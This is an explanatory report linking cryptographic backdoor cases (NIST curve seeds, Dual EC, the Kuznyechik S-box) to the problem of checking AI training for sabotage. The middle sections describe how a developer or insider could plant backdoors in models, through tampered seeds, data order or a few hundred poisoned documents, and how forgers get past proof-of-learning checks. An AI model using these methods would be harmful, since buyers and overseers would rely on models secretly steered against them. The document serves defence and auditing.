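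Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated the difference by making curves that pass a similar check and have coefficients beginning with BADA55EC. About one coefficient in 2³² begins this way, and about one curve in 2¹⁵ met their strict security criteria, so they expected to need about 2⁴⁷ seeds. With 41 graphics cards, they found the 256-bit curve within seven hours.

The NSA supplied the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves. In 2019 NIST said in response to a freedom of information request that it had no documents about their source, according to the correspondence in Weis, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best account comes from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds in 1997. Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, report that he told them by email that each seed was the hash of a joke, something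 like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter. He had forgotten the exact words, and said the NSA could prove its innocence if it could remember them.

Solinas died in early 2023. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda then offered $12,288 for the original phrases, or three times as much if the winner gave the money to charity. His *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* splits the prize, with half for the first person to recover the phrase behind any of five seeds and half for the first to recover all five. Bernstein and Lange had tried many phrases before giving up, and by August 2024 they knew of nobody who had succeeded.

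Finding the phrases would support Solinas's story, but it would not prove that nobody chose the curves for a weakness. Bernstein and Lange point out that someone looking for a weak curve could try joke phrases as easily as random numbers. In an office of 20 people, there are 1,330 ways to pick the two or three who deserve a raise. Varying the wording, capitals, punctuation and counter brings the total to well over a billion, so even if the story is true, someone could have searched for a weakness that affects one curve in a billion.

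Valsorda does not think the NSA planted a weak curve. He relies on an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that the NSA, which could only search by trying seeds, would have found a weak curve only if such curves were fairly common. In one of their examples, 2²⁰⁹ of roughly 2²⁵⁶ curves would be weak. Koblitz and Menezes find it very unlikely that researchers would have missed such a large family for so long. Valsorda adds that anyone who discovered such a weakness could exploit it, so it would make a poor backdoor for an agency whose own government uses the curves.

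Bernstein and Lange dispute both steps of Koblitz and Menezes's argument. They say that people discover weak curves by studying possible attacks, and that a large family of weak curves is not necessarily easier to notice than a small one. Few of the experts who could find such an attack are looking for it.

They also describe a way to exploit a much smaller family of weak curves. For a 256-bit prime, the saboteur generates roughly 2⁶⁴ weak curves, each from its own secret key, and roughly 2⁶⁴ curves from seeds. The number of points on each curve lies in a range only about 2¹³⁰ wide, so there is a good chance that a weak curve and a seeded curve have the same number of points. The saboteur can then find an isogeny, a map between the two curves, and use it to transfer the attack from the weak curve to the seeded one. Koblitz and Menezes estimate that this would take at least 2⁸⁶ basic operations,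 which they think was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997. Bernstein and Lange calculate that enough ordinary processors to do it in a year would have cost about 10% of the agency's budget.

This shows that arithmetic alone did not rule out a backdoor, but a backdoor would require a family of weak curves that nobody has shown to exist. The evidence against the NIST curves is much weaker than the evidence against Dual EC, for which researchers have built and used a backdoor. The unexplained seeds show that the NSA was free to search for a weak curve, but not that it knew of one. Drawing the seeds from public randomness in 1997 would have settled the question with almost no effort.

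### The Kuznyechik and Streebog table

Researchers found a pattern in constants that the designers of two Russian standards had described as patternless. The hash function Streebog, a standard since 2012, and the cipher Kuznyechik, since 2015, use the same substitution table. Like the AES table, it replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The AES designers explained their table, which comes from a simple mathematical operation, but the Russian designers published only the list of numbers.

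The cryptographer Léo Perrin and two colleagues found two different ways to generate the table from smaller parts. Perrin then found a third and much simpler one, which he published in 2019 in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*. It needs three short equations and a few constants. In a summary he last updated in 2020, Perrin's *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, he counts about 2⁸²·⁶ tables of this kind, out of about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible tables. The chance that a random table is one of them is therefore

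2⁸²·⁶ / 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹

This is about as likely as winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

Shishkin and Marshalko, two editors of the proposal to make Kuznyechik an international standard, had defended the table in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* (2018). They wrote that it came from a pseudo-random search in 2007 for tables that resist several known attacks. "No secret structure was enforced", they said, adding that any table can be described in many ways.

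Hardly any table has a description this short, though every table has many descriptions. Selecting tables for security could make the pattern likely only if it rejected all but about one table in 2¹⁶⁰⁰, and no computer could examine enough tables to do that. The designers might have picked at random from the special family, but Perrin considers it misleading to call that random, like promising random numbers up to a million and then rolling dice. In October 2019 he met the table's reported designer, who still said that it was random and that he had lost the program that made it.

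The pattern could matter for security. The Russian table sorts 240 of the 256 inputs into 16 groups of 15, using multiplication in a special number system, and maps each group to outputs related by addition. In one known type of backdoored cipher, secret groupings survive all the scrambling, so an attacker can follow them from the message to the encrypted text. The Russian table's groups are not quite the right kind for this. But Streebog's mixing step uses the same number system, and Perrin and Bonnetain (2019) say in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness* that nobody yet fully understands how the two interact.

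The case all but proves that the designers' account was false or seriously incomplete, but it doesn't prove that they planted a backdoor, because Perrin had found no attack that uses the pattern. They might have wanted a table that is easy to build into hardware, although keeping the structure secret would have denied everyone else that benefit. Perrin says users don't need to know the motive, and advises them to avoid both algorithms until the designers explain how they made them. A standards body can apply the same rule without accusing anyone, because it only has to check whether the explanation accounts for the numbers.

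### Free choices in training a model

An AI developer makes many more unexplained choices than the designer of a cipher. Some involve random numbers, which training software normally gets from a generator whose starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence. Others are ordinary human decisions about data and goals.

| Choice | What the developer decides | What a dishonest developer could do |
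|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The number that starts the generator | Train with many seeds and release the most useful result |
| Initial weights | The values of the weights before training | Hide a pattern in values that look random |
| Data order | Which examples the model sees first, and which ones together | Arrange harmless examples so that they have a harmful combined effect |
| Data selection | Which texts to collect, filter out, repeat or write | Include examples that teach a hidden behaviour |
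| Feedback instructions | What human raters or scoring programs should reward | Reward answers that favour a person or company |

When Bernstein and colleagues searched through curves, they could test a seed in a tiny fraction of a second. An AI developer searching through seeds may have to train a model for each one, so finding a one-in-a-million result would take about a million training runs. That is not feasible for the main training of a large model. The last stage of training takes far less computation, and a developer might repeat it 100 times and release the version whose slant suits them best. But a model would hardly ever acquire a particular trigger phrase by chance.

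A saboteur can do better by constructing the random numbers than by searching for good ones. A saboteur can hide a backdoor in the undetectability theorem's two simple kinds of network by tampering with the random numbers alone. Other researchers have planted backdoors by changing only the order of the training data, or only the random crops and colour changes that developers apply to training images. The ordering attack can work even when every example is clean, because each training step depends on a small batch of examples and on the weights left by earlier batches.

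In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) studied how popular machine-learning software handles randomness and found no common policy for setting seeds. Some software set them from a fixed piece of text or the computer's clock, either of which an attacker could guess. An attacker could also tamper with one of the many libraries that developers download. Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that scans a library's source code for functions that use random numbers and replaces the insecure ones when the program runs.

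They tested it on PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries. Analysing the source code in advance to check the rules caused a moderate slowdown. Running statistical tests on the numbers during training caused a significant slowdown, which they could reduce by testing only some of the numbers and running the tests in the background. They thought using cryptographic generators everywhere would add too much overhead.

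Tampered randomness can also corrupt the tests that a buyer relies on. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a method for certifying how far someone could alter an input, such as a photograph, without changing a classifier's answer. The tester adds random noise to the input many thousands of times and counts how often the most common answer comes up. If that share is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified distance in the usual version is

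R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, using the bell-shaped normal distribution. A share of 84% gives a distance of about σ, and 98% gives about 2σ.

The formula is valid only if the noise has the stated distribution. For an input at distance d from a straight boundary between two answers, the formula then gives exactly d. If the generator secretly supplied noise half as wide, fewer of the altered inputs would cross the boundary, and the formula would give 2d, making the classifier seem twice as robust as it is.

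Dahiya and colleagues made a subtler change, altering one bit in every 64 that a common generator produced. This distorted the shape of the noise and made the certified distance wrong by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed NIST's suite of randomness tests with its default settings, so the researchers want NIST to update its guidance for machine learning. A buyer can avoid much of the problem by repeating the certification with a generator from another source.

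Better generators and tests mainly protect honest developers from bad software. They do little to stop a dishonest developer, who can choose a seed deliberately and run it through a perfect generator. The output would pass every statistical test, just as the BADA55 curves pass every check on their seeds.

### What an advance commitment would prove

A developer can limit its own freedom by publishing a commitment before training starts. It packages the training code, the data list and ordering rule, and the feedback instructions, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes a hash of the whole package. An auditor who later sees the files can use the hash to confirm that they have not changed.

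A commitment to the seed has an obvious gap, because the developer could have tried many seeds before committing to one. Public randomness closes it:

1. The developer publishes the hash of everything except the seed.
2. A public draw takes place on a date fixed in advance.
3. The developer hashes the draw together with the commitment, and uses the result as the seed for the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice.

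The developer now has to commit to the rest before it learns the seed. In the simple networks covered by the undetectability theorem, this would take away the saboteur's control over the random numbers. It would also prevent the attack on data order, provided the software shuffled the data as the committed rule requires. The procedure would take almost no resources compared with training a model.

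However, a developer could publish 100 commitments, train 100 models and mention only the one it liked. To prevent this, a buyer would need a public register of all the developer's runs, including abandoned ones, and a limit on how many the developer may start. Training runs sometimes fail or need changes halfway through, so the developer would have to record a reason for each change. Every exception would still give it back some freedom to choose among results.

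The hash also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the files, because the developer could commit to clean data and train on something else. To rule this out, somebody has to verify that the training ran as stated, which takes much more work than comparing hashes.

Even if the developer followed its commitment exactly, the files could still be bad. Feedback instructions are the easiest to judge because they may be short enough for people to read and criticise, like the specification of a cipher. Readers would notice an instruction to favour a particular company, but they might miss a subtler one. Human raters or scoring models also may not apply the instructions as written.

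A developer has far more freedom in choosing its data list than in choosing any constant. If it has 20 settings for filtering the data, such as the minimum length of a page or the treatment of duplicates, and two defensible values for each, it can produce 2²⁰ different data sets. Bernstein and colleagues tried the same number of curve procedures. If the developer can also decide separately whether to include each of 1,000 documents, those decisions alone allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

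A bigger problem than the number of options is that a saboteur who controls training data can write examples of exactly the behaviour they want. Someone hashing phrases cannot steer the output and has to keep trying until they get lucky. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 such training documents to plant a simple backdoor. A rule such as "use all public web pages above a certain quality score" would not prevent this, because a saboteur can write pages that meet it, and an honest developer could commit to a poisoned data set without knowing it.

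Random sampling would make such an attack harder. If the developer committed to a collection of documents and a later public draw selected one in ten for training, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to plant about 2,500. But the developer would also lose 90% of its data, including some of the best. Developers choose their data carefully because it strongly affects how good the model is, so few would accept leaving much of that choice to chance.

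A committed data list would be more useful after something goes wrong than before training, when an inspector who reads a random sample will probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents. Once somebody has found a suspicious trigger phrase, a simple program can search every document for it. If the phrase appears, the list can show where those documents came from and who added them, the kind of record that let investigators explain the Debian flaw. If it does not appear, the developer may have trained on data outside the list, or the model may have learned the behaviour from examples that never contain the exact phrase.

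## Independent implementations and repeated training

A well-explained design can still fail when someone turns it into software, because programmers make mistakes and a dishonest one can hide a weakness in the code. Cryptographers guard against both with independent implementations. If two teams follow the specification correctly, their programs produce the same output from the same input, so a difference means at least one program is wrong. AI buyers cannot copy this check directly, because a second team cannot build the same model from a description of it.

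### Comparing two programs

Programmers usually start with test vectors, such as this one from the AES standard, in hexadecimal:

- Key: 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f
- Message: 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff
- Correct output: 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a

One test vector is not enough to catch every programming error. If a programmer mistypes one of the 256 entries in the cipher's substitution table, a random test has only about a 54% chance of using the mistyped entry, because encrypting a message with a key of this length takes 200 lookups, including those that prepare the key. Ten random tests raise the chance to 99.96%. When two programs disagree, the teams print the data after each step and look for the first place where it differs.

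Comparing implementations can also expose deliberate changes, but a saboteur could write a program that misbehaves only when the message is one secret 16-byte block. Each random test would have a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of hitting that block. But a program for AES is short, so anyone who read the code would see the extra lines.

Comparing outputs helps less when the output should be random. Debian's flawed software produced keys that worked normally with other programs, so exchanging messages with those programs would not have revealed the flaw.

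### Bugs in the designers' own code

Teams that enter a cryptographic competition submit a reference implementation, a program that shows how their design should work. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) found bugs in 41 of the 86 reference implementations submitted to the SHA-3 competition (*Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*).

One of the bugs was in every implementation that the designers of BLAKE, a finalist, submitted. It let someone alter a message without changing the hash the program returned, which defeats the purpose of a hash function. Nobody noticed for seven years. Comparing the designers' programs would probably not have helped, because they all had the bug. Mouha and colleagues used a simple automated method that can find such a bug without a list of correct hashes. It changes the message slightly and checks that the hash changes too.

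The winning design, Keccak, had a different bug in its designers' code. According to *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, the bug had been there since the team's final-round update in January 2011. The code stored some lengths as 32-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 4,294,967,295. If a program hashed one byte and then a chunk of 4,294,967,295 bytes, the code added the two lengths and got zero, so it treated the data as if it would fit in a small area of memory. The data then overwrote the memory beyond it. An attacker who could supply suitable data could run their own code on the victim's computer.

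Python and PHP had both adopted the designers' code, including the bug, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Test vectors were also unlikely to catch it, because they rarely include a four-gigabyte message. Mouha explains in *CVE-2022-37454* that the bug went unnoticed for over a decade, until researchers found it with KLEE, a tool that works through the possible paths in a program and calculates which inputs would lead to a crash.

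### Laboratory validation

US federal agencies can generally buy only cryptographic products that have passed NIST's validation programme. The supplier pays an accredited laboratory to test the product in two stages, starting with each algorithm. NIST's system generates inputs, the product computes the outputs, and the system compares them with the correct ones. Some tests feed each output back in as the next input thousands of times, so that an error at any point is likely to change the final result.

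The laboratory then examines the whole cryptographic module, the part of the product that handles keys and encryption. Its staff read the documentation and source code, and check that the module protects its keys and tests itself when it starts. NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. The certificate covers a particular version of the module.

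These tests catch many ordinary errors, but a product can pass them and still not use an algorithm properly. The laboratory that certified Juniper's software did not notice that the software's second random number generator never ran.

Validation also cannot correct a bad specification. If two teams implement Dual EC with the official P and Q, their programs will produce the same outputs, and anyone who knows the secret d can predict them. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* reports that NIST's list of 30 August 2013 contained 401 validated implementations of the random number standard. Dual EC was in 66 of them, about one in six.

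All but six of the 66 also offered another generator, so the count does not show how many products used Dual EC in practice. It does show that laboratories kept certifying the algorithm for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's public warning. The products passed because they followed the standard, which is what the laboratories were supposed to check.

### Machine-checked proofs

In formal verification, someone writes a precise mathematical statement of what a program should do, then proves that the program does it. The proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tries. A small program called a kernel checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs a good task for AI models, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof, however convincing it looks, and the model can try again.

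Formal verification used to require years of expert work, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. In the project, the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input up to a certain size, and proved it.

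The proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. This holds for programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs do not cover parts of the libraries that the test programs never use.

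A program can give wrong answers without crashing, as the bug in the BLAKE hash function showed by producing incorrect hashes. Proving that a program follows its specification therefore takes more than proving that it never crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its specification, and that the main project found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

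In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which specify what is being proved and how the processor behaves. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for conversations between two people, not Signal's whole library.

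Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that those trusted lines are the weak point. Nobody needs to review the proof, but an error in the definitions or the model of the processor can make the proof worthless. The proved statement can also be true but trivial. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

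A program could be proven to follow the Dual EC specification perfectly and still have the backdoor. For an AI buyer, formal verification is most useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that loads the weights or limits which files an AI agent can open. It cannot rule out a secret loyalty in the weights, a property nobody has yet defined precisely.

### Why a second team cannot rebuild a model

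The AES specification defines everything the cipher does. The only complete description of a trained model's behaviour is its weights, together with a fairly short program that runs them. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes. A developer might describe a model in writing as having a certain number of layers, writing good code and refusing dangerous requests. Two teams working from that description would train different models, and the differences would not show that either model was faulty.

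A buyer of an open-weight model can run the same weights in two separately written programs. If the results differ by more than small rounding errors, one of the programs is faulty or somebody has tampered with it. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because both programs would reproduce it.

### Rerunning the same training

A model's full training recipe is the closest thing it has to a specification. The recipe includes the data, the code, the order of the examples and the random numbers. An auditor who had all of it could repeat the training and compare the weights. If every weight matched, the auditor would know that the developer had followed the recipe, without having to guess a trigger or interpret the weights.

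In practice, honest runs on different types of chip produce different weights, because computers round the result of each calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Training chips split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different types of chip split them differently. The resulting differences carry into the next training step and grow over many steps.

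Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to keep two runs identical. The method is "optimistic" because nobody checks the training unless someone has doubts about it. It works like this:

1. The developer trains with more precise numbers than the finished model needs, such as 64 bits instead of 32, and rounds the results after each layer of the network. This removes most of the differences between chips.
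2. When a result is close to the halfway point between two rounded values, the developer records whether it rounded up or down.
3. At regular intervals, the developer hashes the weights. It then hashes these results together in pairs, and the new results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and a change to any of the saved weights changes the final hash.
4. If the customer becomes suspicious, an auditor gets the recipe and the rounding records and repeats the training. Where the auditor's chip would round the other way, the auditor follows the record.
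5. The auditor compares final hashes with the developer. If they differ, the two work down the tree to find the first interval in which their weights diverge. With 1,024 saved points, this takes about ten comparisons.
6. If they still disagree about who is right, a judge can examine that interval without repeating the whole run.

Rounding to whole numbers shows why the records matter. If the developer's chip gets 2.5001 and the auditor's gets 2.4999, the results would round to 3 and 2 without a record. The auditor follows the record and rounds up, so both get 3. But copying the direction every time would create new mismatches. If the developer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3, but an auditor who copied the developer's rounding down would get 2. The developer therefore records a direction only near the halfway points.

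Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and on the language model GPT-2, with 117 million weights, which they trained further on Shakespeare. Runs on three types of Nvidia chip matched exactly. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor needed only around 20 corrections per step.

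Repeating the training run exactly would expose a developer who secretly added poisoned documents, edited the weights afterwards or stopped training early to save money. It would also expose an insider who interfered with the run without the company's knowledge. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a real case in which an intern sabotaged the training of a language model at ByteDance.

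The auditor needs about as much computing power as the developer, however. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training text. The following estimates assume chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $2 an hour:

| Weights | Training text | Chip-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4 trillion tokens | 117,000 | $230,000 |
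| 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | $9 million |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 25 million | $50 million |

If the measured overhead stayed the same, auditing the largest of these models would cost $65 million to $85 million. It could cost much more, because the method needs higher-precision arithmetic, which AI chips do far more slowly than low-precision arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues also had not adapted the method to training spread across many chips, which is how developers train all large models. For now, it suits small models and short periods of further training, such as when a company pays a supplier to adapt an existing model to the company's documents.

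The developer must also let the auditor see the data and weights. It keeps a little freedom, because it could try different rounding decisions near the halfway points and choose the model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues think this would not let the developer plant a backdoor of its choice, because it would still have to train on the agreed data.

Poisoned data in the agreed recipe is a much bigger gap. If a saboteur had slipped 250 poisoned documents into the recipe, the auditor would train on the same documents and get the same backdoor, and the hashes would match. An auditor who reused the developer's random numbers would also reproduce any backdoor hidden in them, unless those numbers came from a public draw.

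### Cheaper checks on training

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning as a way for an auditor to check training without repeating all of it. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and the auditor repeats the intervals in which the weights changed most, on the theory that a forger would need suspiciously large jumps. The auditor accepts small differences because honest runs on different chips do not match exactly.

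Other researchers broke this scheme by exploiting both rules. A forger can keep the largest changes genuine so that they pass inspection, and hide false steps in the intervals the verifier skips. A forger can also construct steps that are wrong by less than the permitted difference. According to Zhao and colleagues, later work showed that proving such a scheme secure would require solving hard open problems about how neural networks learn. They say nobody has found a more efficient way to verify training than repeating it.

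Their own scheme aims only to make cheating unprofitable. The verifier fixes the random seeds in advance and repeats a few randomly chosen stages, and the developer loses money if any fails. This takes a small fraction of the work of a full run, and it should deter a supplier from skipping some of the training to save money.

An intelligence agency would care much less about a fine. If it tampered with one stage out of 100 and the verifier repeated five at random, the verifier would have a 5% chance of catching the tampering. To raise that to 95%, the verifier would have to repeat 95 stages.

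Cryptographers can also construct a proof that a computation was done correctly. Anyone can check the proof with little computation, without seeing the data or trusting an auditor, but producing one for training is very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, using a network of only 10 million weights. Their method took six seconds for a similar step, including the audit. Another option is to train on chips that run the computation in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran. But an attacker who extracted the signing key from even one chip could forge these statements.

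### Retraining fully open models

The developers of fully open models, such as the OLMo models, publish their training data and code, so anyone with enough computing power can retrain these models without permission. By the estimates above, a government or a large company could easily afford to retrain a model with seven billion weights, and a university might manage it too. Outsiders cannot retrain the strongest current models because their developers keep the training data secret.

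Someone who retrains a fully open model can also change the training recipe to investigate a suspicion. If the original model favours a certain company, researchers can remove a group of documents, train again and see whether the slant disappears. This could identify the source of the slant, which no amount of testing the finished model would do. Each attempt requires another training run, so researchers would probably start with smaller models or only the last stage of training.

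Splitting the data could weaken a backdoor that nobody has noticed. If researchers randomly divided training data containing 250 poisoned documents into four parts and trained a model on each, each model would see about 62 of those documents. In Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, 100 documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, so probably none of the four models would have one. If the models were the same size as the original, the four runs together would take about as much computation as one run on all the data. But as with training on a random sample, each model learns from less text, and an attacker can plant more documents.

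With the clean models, testers would have the trusted comparison that buyers of AI models normally lack. But they would still need to find an input on which the original model behaves differently, and the undetectability theorem shows that this can be infeasible. Training with a new seed or different data also changes many answers, so a different answer does not prove that anyone tampered with the original.

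Retraining a model with the published recipe unchanged would expose a developer that had released weights from a different, secret recipe, but it would not reveal poisoned documents in the published data. Retraining after removing some of the documents would also miss the poisoned ones if they were not in the group removed.

### Comparing models from several developers

A buyer that cannot repeat any training can still buy models from several developers and ask each model the same questions. If someone has planted a backdoor in only one of the models, its answer should differ from the others when the trigger appears in real use, so the buyer does not have to find the trigger beforehand. Asking three similarly priced models costs about three times as much as asking one, which is trivial compared with the cost of retraining.

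This works only if the models do not fail in the same way, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. A buyer who compared two typical models would therefore see them disagree only 40% of the time when both were wrong, instead of 67%.

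In a second set of 349 models, answering questions that mostly had ten options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and an answer key can contain mistakes. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A buyer that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

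Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

If n forecasts have equally large errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

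σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging three forecasts with ρ = 0.77 gives a variance of about 0.85σ², only 15% lower than that of a single forecast. The reduction would be 67% for three independent forecasts and 53% for forecasts from three people with a correlation of 0.2.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and models might share a deliberate backdoor much less often. An insider at one company cannot normally tamper with a competitor's model. But someone who publishes poisoned text on the web could reach every developer that collects it, and all their models might then respond to the same trigger. Comparing models is therefore a better defence against a dishonest developer or employee than against poisoned public data.

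Models can also be related without buyers knowing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that a Google model and one from the company Writer were connected, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In the South Korean contest, Naver Cloud turned out to have used a component from Alibaba. Before treating two models as independent, a buyer can measure how often they make the same mistakes. A very high rate would be a good reason to ask the suppliers whether the models are related.

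Models' answers are easiest to compare when they are short, such as "approve" or "refuse". Two honest models asked for a computer program will write different ones, and somebody has to decide whether the differences matter. Using another AI model as the judge introduces a bias. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

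Comparing models can produce many false alarms. If two honest models disagree on 10% of 10,000 requests, staff have to review 1,000 disagreements, and perhaps none of them involves a backdoor. Sending every request to three suppliers also exposes the buyer's confidential information to three companies instead of one, unless the buyer runs the models on its own machines.

A buyer can reduce both problems by comparing models only before important actions, such as making a large payment or changing a security system's code. If both models must approve an action, someone who controls a backdoor in one of them can block actions, but a harmful action would still need the other model's approval.

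## Reviews after failures and the independence of reviewers

Open competitions, public constants and repeated training aim to catch a bad design before anyone relies on it. When they fail, a standards body has to find out why, but it may be reluctant to examine its own mistakes closely. Outside reviewers can be more critical, but they usually depend on the body for documents. NIST's reviewers depended on NIST in this way after Dual EC, and the people who now examine AI companies from the inside depend on those companies.

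### The 2014 review of NIST

NIST began reviewing its cryptographic work in November 2013, two months after the press reports about Dual EC. Its staff did a technical review and went back over how the standard had developed, but NIST held no formal internal investigation. It sought an independent judgement from outsiders.

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a standing group that advises NIST's director, recruited seven experts in April 2014:

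- Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols
- Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton
- Steve Lipner, who directed software security at Microsoft
- Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer
- Ellen Richey, Visa's chief legal and risk officer
- Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Fran Schrotter, chief operating officer of ANSI

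Two of the reviewers had ties to organisations involved in the Dual EC affair. One had a tie to ANSI, which accredited X9, the committee through which Dual EC had reached NIST. The other, Rivest, had co-founded RSA, the company that made Dual EC a default. This doesn't seem to have made him lenient, since he wrote one of the harshest reports.

The experts had little time. They received their instructions on 24 April, held two conference calls and one full-day meeting, and mostly finished their reports in June. They asked whether anyone from the NSA would come to the meeting, but nobody from the agency came. NIST told them that the NSA's procedures were outside the scope of the review.

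The reviewers also gave conflicting accounts of which documents they could see. In the collected reports NIST published, Cerf wrote that the group had completely open access, including to files gathered for freedom of information requests. Richey and Rivest wrote that they had not seen those files, and Preneel had looked only briefly at some of those released by then. Felten understood that some documents were still awaiting legal review and promised to revise his assessment if necessary. Part of the problem, according to the minutes, was that the NSA was reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release. NIST could only ask it to hurry, so the agency under suspicion influenced when the reviewers could read the letters.

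The seven could not write a joint report either. NIST told them they could submit only individual findings, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act regulates groups that give US agencies collective advice. The standing committee, which could legally advise NIST as a group, then drew up its own recommendations and adopted them on 14 July 2014.

The committee praised NIST for being forthcoming and believed that its staff had reconstructed the events in good faith, given the records and time available. It made three main recommendations:

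- **Openness.** NIST should document how it develops each standard, involve more academic and industry cryptographers, and use open competitions where appropriate.
- **Expertise.** NIST should hire more technical staff who can judge critical questions for themselves, and bring in outside experts on specific topics.
- **The NSA.** NIST may ask the NSA for advice, but it has to be able to judge that advice for itself and "reject it when warranted".

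The third recommendation depends on the second. According to Felten, NIST had no elliptic curve experts on its staff when it approved Dual EC, so it could not have judged the NSA's advice even if it had wanted to.

### Where the experts disagreed

Because the experts wrote separately, readers can see that they disagreed about some basic points. Rivest thought Dual EC almost certainly contained an NSA backdoor, and Felten thought it highly likely. Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm. Preneel judged that NIST had been negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it had also been complicit. He could not rule out that somebody had pressured NIST's staff, and he wasn't sure such pressure would have left a trace in the files.

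Rivest and Felten also differed over whom the backdoor endangered. Rivest called it "custom", because only the NSA could use it as long as the agency kept its secret number safe. Felten argued that every suspected NSA backdoor in NIST's standards also made users less secure against criminals and foreign spies. The Juniper case, which became public the following year, supports Felten, because the intruders didn't need the NSA's secret number.

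Preneel found it a very weak excuse that changing the constants would have hurt companies that had already built products. Two computers that exchange encrypted messages must use the same cipher, but they can use different random number generators. NIST could therefore have allowed new constants without breaking any existing products.

Their proposed remedies went well beyond the committee's:

- Rivest wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether any current standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knew. If the agency refused to answer, NIST should plan to replace every standard with significant NSA input, unless it had a security proof that cryptographers accepted. He also suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, roughly two for each standard.
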